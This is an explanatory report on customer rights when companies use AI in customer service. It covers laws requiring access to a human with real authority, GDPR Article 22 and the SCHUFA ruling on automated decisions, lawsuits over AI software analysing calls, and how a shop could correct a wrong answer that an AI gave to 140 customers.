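A customer who knows that AI wrote a reply may still have no way to get a mistake in it corrected. There is a good case that companies also owe customers access to a person who can fix the problem, a real human decision when a lot depends on it, notice when software analyses their calls, and a correction when the same wrong answer went to many people. Several governments have recently made rules on access to a person, but these deal much more with how quickly someone answers than with what that person can do.

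### A person who can change the outcome

Suppose the electronics shop's AI agent told the laptop's owner that he had 30 days to return it. A week later the same agent, now working from the current page, refuses his return. The refusal follows the shop's policy, but he needs someone who can read the earlier message and decide whether the shop should honour it.

*Ley 10/2025* (BOE, 2025), Spain's customer service law, gives customers the right to ask for a person at any point in a chatbot conversation. It covers basic services such as energy, water and passenger transport, along with larger consumer businesses. A customer who is unhappy with the worker can ask for a supervisor or a quality department, which must deal with them in the same conversation or, if the transfer would take more than three minutes, on the same working day. A company that turns down a request must give specific reasons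 and can't send a generic reply.

The law requires companies to answer 95% of requests for a person within three minutes "on average". It isn't obvious how a company should measure this, because it mixes a percentage with an average. The English summary in Clifford Chance's *Customer service under consumer protection law* (2026) has the same ambiguity. El Derecho's *Ley 10/2025 de atención a la clientela* (2026) confirms that companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply.

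California's Right to Human Customer Service Act takes effect four days later. According to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), a large company must connect a customer with a person within 15 minutes or schedule the conversation within one business day. The act also bans passing off a chatbot as human. The report puts the maximum penalty at $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one, but PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) puts it at $5,000 per violation.

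Brazil restored a similar right in October 2026, after relaxing it during the pandemic. According to Grupo de Diarios América's *Decreto determina que sac tenha atendente humano*, every channel must offer a route to a person, so a bank that answers by email has to include a link.

In the US Congress, the Keep Call Centers in America Act would go further on speed. It would require disclosure of AI at the start and, on request, immediate transfer to a person in the United States, according to the Office of Senator Gallego's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section* (2025). congress.wiki's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* describes the same right in the House version. The Senate bill went to committee on 29 July 2025, according to GovInfo's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025), and that is the latest action listed on the bill tracker page wtfvote.us'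 *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*. The bill also aims to keep jobs in the country. Mitchell (2025), in *The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support*, reports that industry analysts expected it to create more problems than it solved.

| Rule | Who has to comply | How fast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, Law 10/2025 | Basic services of any size; other consumer businesses with 250 workers, over €50 million in turnover or over €43 million in assets | Three minutes for 95% of requests | In force, with compliance due by 28 December |
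| California, AB 1609 | Businesses with at least $500 million in annual revenue | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Brazil, Decree 13.135 | Regulated services, including telecoms, banks, utilities and health plans | At any time, through every channel | Issued in October with 20 days to comply |
| US, Keep Call Centers in America Act | Businesses that provide customer service | Immediately | No reported progress beyond committee; lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it |

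The main difficulty is that a person may have no more power than the chatbot. Spain's law requires training but doesn't require the worker, or even the supervisor, to have authority over the result. No such requirement appears in the accounts of the California and Brazilian rules either, though Ricardo Morishita, who heads Brazil's consumer agency, said customers must be able to reach somebody who can give them "an effective answer". On Taobao, AI drafts made workers faster but didn't reduce repeat contacts, probably because the refund rules stayed the same. Customers who reach a person sooner could be similarly disappointed if that person applies the same rules.

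The human agent may also be sending AI drafts. The laptop's owner could ask for a human, wait three minutes, and get a reply written by the same model but sent under a worker's name. Spain's law defines the right as service by a person and "not in an automatic or mechanical way". Lawmakers probably had machines in mind, but a customer could try to argue that approving drafts without reading them is also mechanical.

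A company could let any worker honour a promise found in the chat log at a cost of up to £250, and require them to pass anything larger to a named colleague within a day. Without a limit, the most persistent customers would get the best terms. If the shop refunds £900 for the laptop and resells it second-hand for £700, honouring the promise costs it about £200, so a worker could settle the customer's case in one conversation.

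Companies also need enough staff to answer. A Slashdot reader predicted that companies would schedule calls for the next day and then say that the customer didn't pick up. Spain partly addresses this by making the company prove that it complied. PYMNTS reports that the software suppliers Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building handovers into their AI products, and that Zendesk has stopped charging for conversations a human finishes. This makes handovers cheaper for Zendesk's clients, but Zendesk loses a fee each time.

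### A human decision when the stakes are high

Some replies explain the rules, while others give customers decisions that affect them. If a bank closes a customer's account by mistake, she may be unable to pay her rent. A person who hears her side might see at once that the software has misread a payment. For decisions like that, access to a human afterwards may come too late.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view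 and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for health data.

The leading ruling on the article is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency. SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to repay a debt. A lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the details as trade secrets and said its clients made the actual decisions.

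The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise OQ could have been left without an explanation, because SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one for a decision it hadn't made, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can't wait for each customer to object.

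As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the result depends on the referring German court's factual finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. How people used the score mattered more than who officially made the final decision.

That reasoning could apply to AI drafts. If an insurer's software recommends refusing 1,000 claims and workers approve 990 of the refusals, a customer could argue that the recommendation was the decision. This differs from SCHUFA, though, because an insurer that runs its own software can explain the result. That mostly removes the gap that worried the court. The customer might do better with the simpler argument that nobody at the insurer really decided anything. The court didn't settle how much human review would defeat that argument.

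An approval rate of 99% doesn't prove rubber-stamping either, since the software may usually be right. Planting some deliberately wrong refusals would help test for it. If workers approved most of those too, the insurer could hardly claim that the workers were making the decisions.

The court has not ruled on support replies, so the following classification is an inference from the wording of Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling.

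| What an AI agent does | Is it a decision under Article 22? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| States that customers can return opened electronics within 14 days | No, it is information | It describes a general rule and settles nothing about this customer |
| Closes a customer's bank account | Almost certainly | It ends a contract and can cut off access to money |
| Refuses an insurance claim | Very probably | It determines whether the insurer pays |
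| Rejects the return of an opened laptop | Unclear | It applies the rule to one order, but the shop could argue that the effect isn't significant enough |
| Tells a customer that her policy doesn't cover the damage, so she needn't claim | Unclear | It looks like information but can have the same result as a refusal |

The hardest case is a customer who never submits a claim because the insurer's AI agent turned her away. The agent could do this to thousands of people without recording a refusal, and Article 22 might never apply because the insurer made no formal decision. These customers could argue that it should apply, since the SCHUFA court said that a narrow reading of "decision" would risk letting companies circumvent the article. A simpler protection would be for the agent to add that its answer is general information and that a person will decide any claim the customer submits.

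Article 22 also fits medical advice poorly. A message telling a parent that a child's symptoms can wait until next week may not count as a decision, yet it could do more harm than a refused loan. The ordinary duty of care to the patient is a stronger reason than Article 22 to involve a clinician.

### Notice that software is listening

Agent-assist software for phone calls has to process what the customer says while she is still talking. It transcribes her speech and uses the text to find information or suggest replies for the worker. National Law Review's *Extension Vs. Capability* (2025) describes how this works with Google's Cloud Contact Center AI. A virtual agent can answer the call, and when a person takes over, the software sends them a transcript of the conversation so far.

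The software may keep running on the call after that point. Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Dismisses Complaint Accusing Google of Wiretapping Customer Service Calls* (2024) reports the allegation that the software kept recording and analysing calls to help the worker in real time. A customer who asked for a person because she didn't want to discuss a debt with a machine would have good reason to want to know this.

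The allegation comes from *Ambriz v. Google*, a proposed class action under California's wiretapping law. Misael Ambriz had called the phone company Verizon, which used Google's product. Much of this litigation depends on whether the software supplier is a separate party listening in or an extension of the company the customer called, like a tape recorder on the worker's desk. Under the "capability" test, a supplier counts as a separate party if it can use the calls for its own benefit, even if it never has.

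In June 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the first complaint in *Ambriz v. Google LLC* for a narrower reason. The court noted that Verizon is a telephone company, which the law exempts, and treated Google as Verizon's agent. The plaintiffs tried again with customers of other companies, including a large home improvement chain, according to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025). On 10 February 2025 the court applied the capability test and refused to dismiss the case, as ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) reports. The ruling didn't establish that Google had broken the law.

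The dispute was apparently still at an early stage in August 2026. MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026) describes plaintiffs opposing another motion by Google to dismiss claims about the same product. MLex's summary doesn't name the case, which is probably Ambriz. The plaintiffs argued that Google needed callers' consent and couldn't rely on the privacy policies of the companies they had called.

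Defendants have had some success elsewhere. In *Guerra v. Papa John's*, a federal judge in California ruled without a trial for the pizza chain and Cognizant, a call-centre company. The California Courts Newsroom's *Novel Privacy Ruling Could Narrow Scope of 'Wiretapping' Statute* (2026) reported the decision, which depended on telephone equipment, on 1 July. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026), written for defendants, advises companies to check whether their call centres have any traditional landlines or cellular hardware at the worker's end, because a claim could fail early if they have neither. If other courts agree, a customer's rights could depend on how the worker's headset connects to the network, which is unrelated to why she might object to the software.

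The capability test is also awkward because it lets a customer bring a claim over a supplier's ability to use her words, even if the supplier never used them. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* examines whether such a plaintiff has the kind of injury federal courts require.

Whatever the courts decide, a company can tell callers what is happening. Callers who hear "This call may be recorded for quality purposes" can infer that a manager might listen later, but not that another company's software is analysing the conversation now. A better notice would be "Google software transcribes this call and suggests answers to our staff. Press 2 to speak to us without it."

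The second sentence is harder to provide than the first, because a company that offers a call without the software needs workers who can still answer questions unaided. Without that option, a customer with an urgent problem can only accept the software or hang up, so her consent means little. The case for a separate notice is weaker in a written chat, where customers already expect the company to keep what they type. They may still not expect it to send their messages to an outside AI supplier.

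### When the same wrong answer reached 140 customers

An organisation that finds a faulty AI draft should contact affected customers before they complain, as a carmaker does when it discovers faulty brakes. The software may have given the same wrong answer many times, and the people who received it have no way to know it was wrong.

Suppose an audit at the electronics shop finds that the old returns page led to 140 replies promising 30 days to return opened laptops. The shop should search its log for drafts that used that page, because searching for "30 days" would miss translations and replies that said "a month". At five minutes each, a worker could check all 140 cases in just under 12 hours. She might find that they fall into four groups.

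| Where the customer stands | Number | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| Still within the 14 days | 35 | Give the correct deadline today, with a few extra days if it is close |
| Asked within the 14 days, but they have since run out | 56 | Honour the 30 days, because the wrong answer cost them the chance to return it |
| Asked after the 14 days and still has the laptop | 28 | Write before they pay for postage, and say whether the shop will take it back |
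| Has already sent the laptop back | 21 | Refund it, because they acted on the promise |

Speed matters most for the 35. If their deadlines are evenly spread, each day the shop delays, two or three of them lose the right to return the laptop. The 56 may not need a letter. They already believe they have 30 days, and the shop can make that true by marking their orders so that the next worker doesn't refuse the refund. Whether the law would force the shop to take back the other 28 laptops depends on whether its promise was binding.

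The shop could also honour the 30 days for everyone. If a quarter of the 119 customers who still have their laptops returned them late, and each return cost the shop £200, the bill would be about £6,000, plus £4,200 for the 21 already sent back. A smaller shop might find that hard to afford, but honouring the 30 days would avoid 140 separate arguments about when each customer asked.

The opposite error makes a stronger case for a duty to tell customers. Suppose the draft had wrongly told 140 people that they couldn't return a laptop. The shop couldn't fix that quietly, because none of them would know to ask. If a quarter of them would have returned their laptops, saying nothing would save the shop £7,000 at their expense, and its complaint figures would still look normal.

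Spain's law doesn't clearly require companies to tell customers that they were given false information. Companies must tell customers about incidents that affect a service or its continuity, and utilities and telecoms companies must update everyone affected by a mass breakdown. Neither duty naturally covers a false statement about returns. The law also requires companies to let customers complain quickly about an error, but this does little to help customers who haven't noticed one.

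It is hard to know how often companies correct old answers, because a company that quietly honours a wrong promise has little reason to announce it. Fixing the software does not correct earlier answers. Aesthetify's changes to its chatbot protected later website visitors but did not help anyone who had already read about the invented specialist titles.

A company can trace the customers affected by an error only if it keeps identifiable records of what it told them, and those customers may prefer that it keep less. Customers also don't need to be told about every error, such as a shop misstating its opening hours last Tuesday. A company that sends such corrections will teach people to ignore the important ones. A workable test is whether the correction could still change what the customer does or what the company owes them.

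Health messages will meet that test far more often. If a hospital finds that a faulty draft left urgent warnings out of replies to 140 parents, it has no promise to honour or refund to offer. A clinician should read the original messages that day and start phoning the families whose children seem most at risk.
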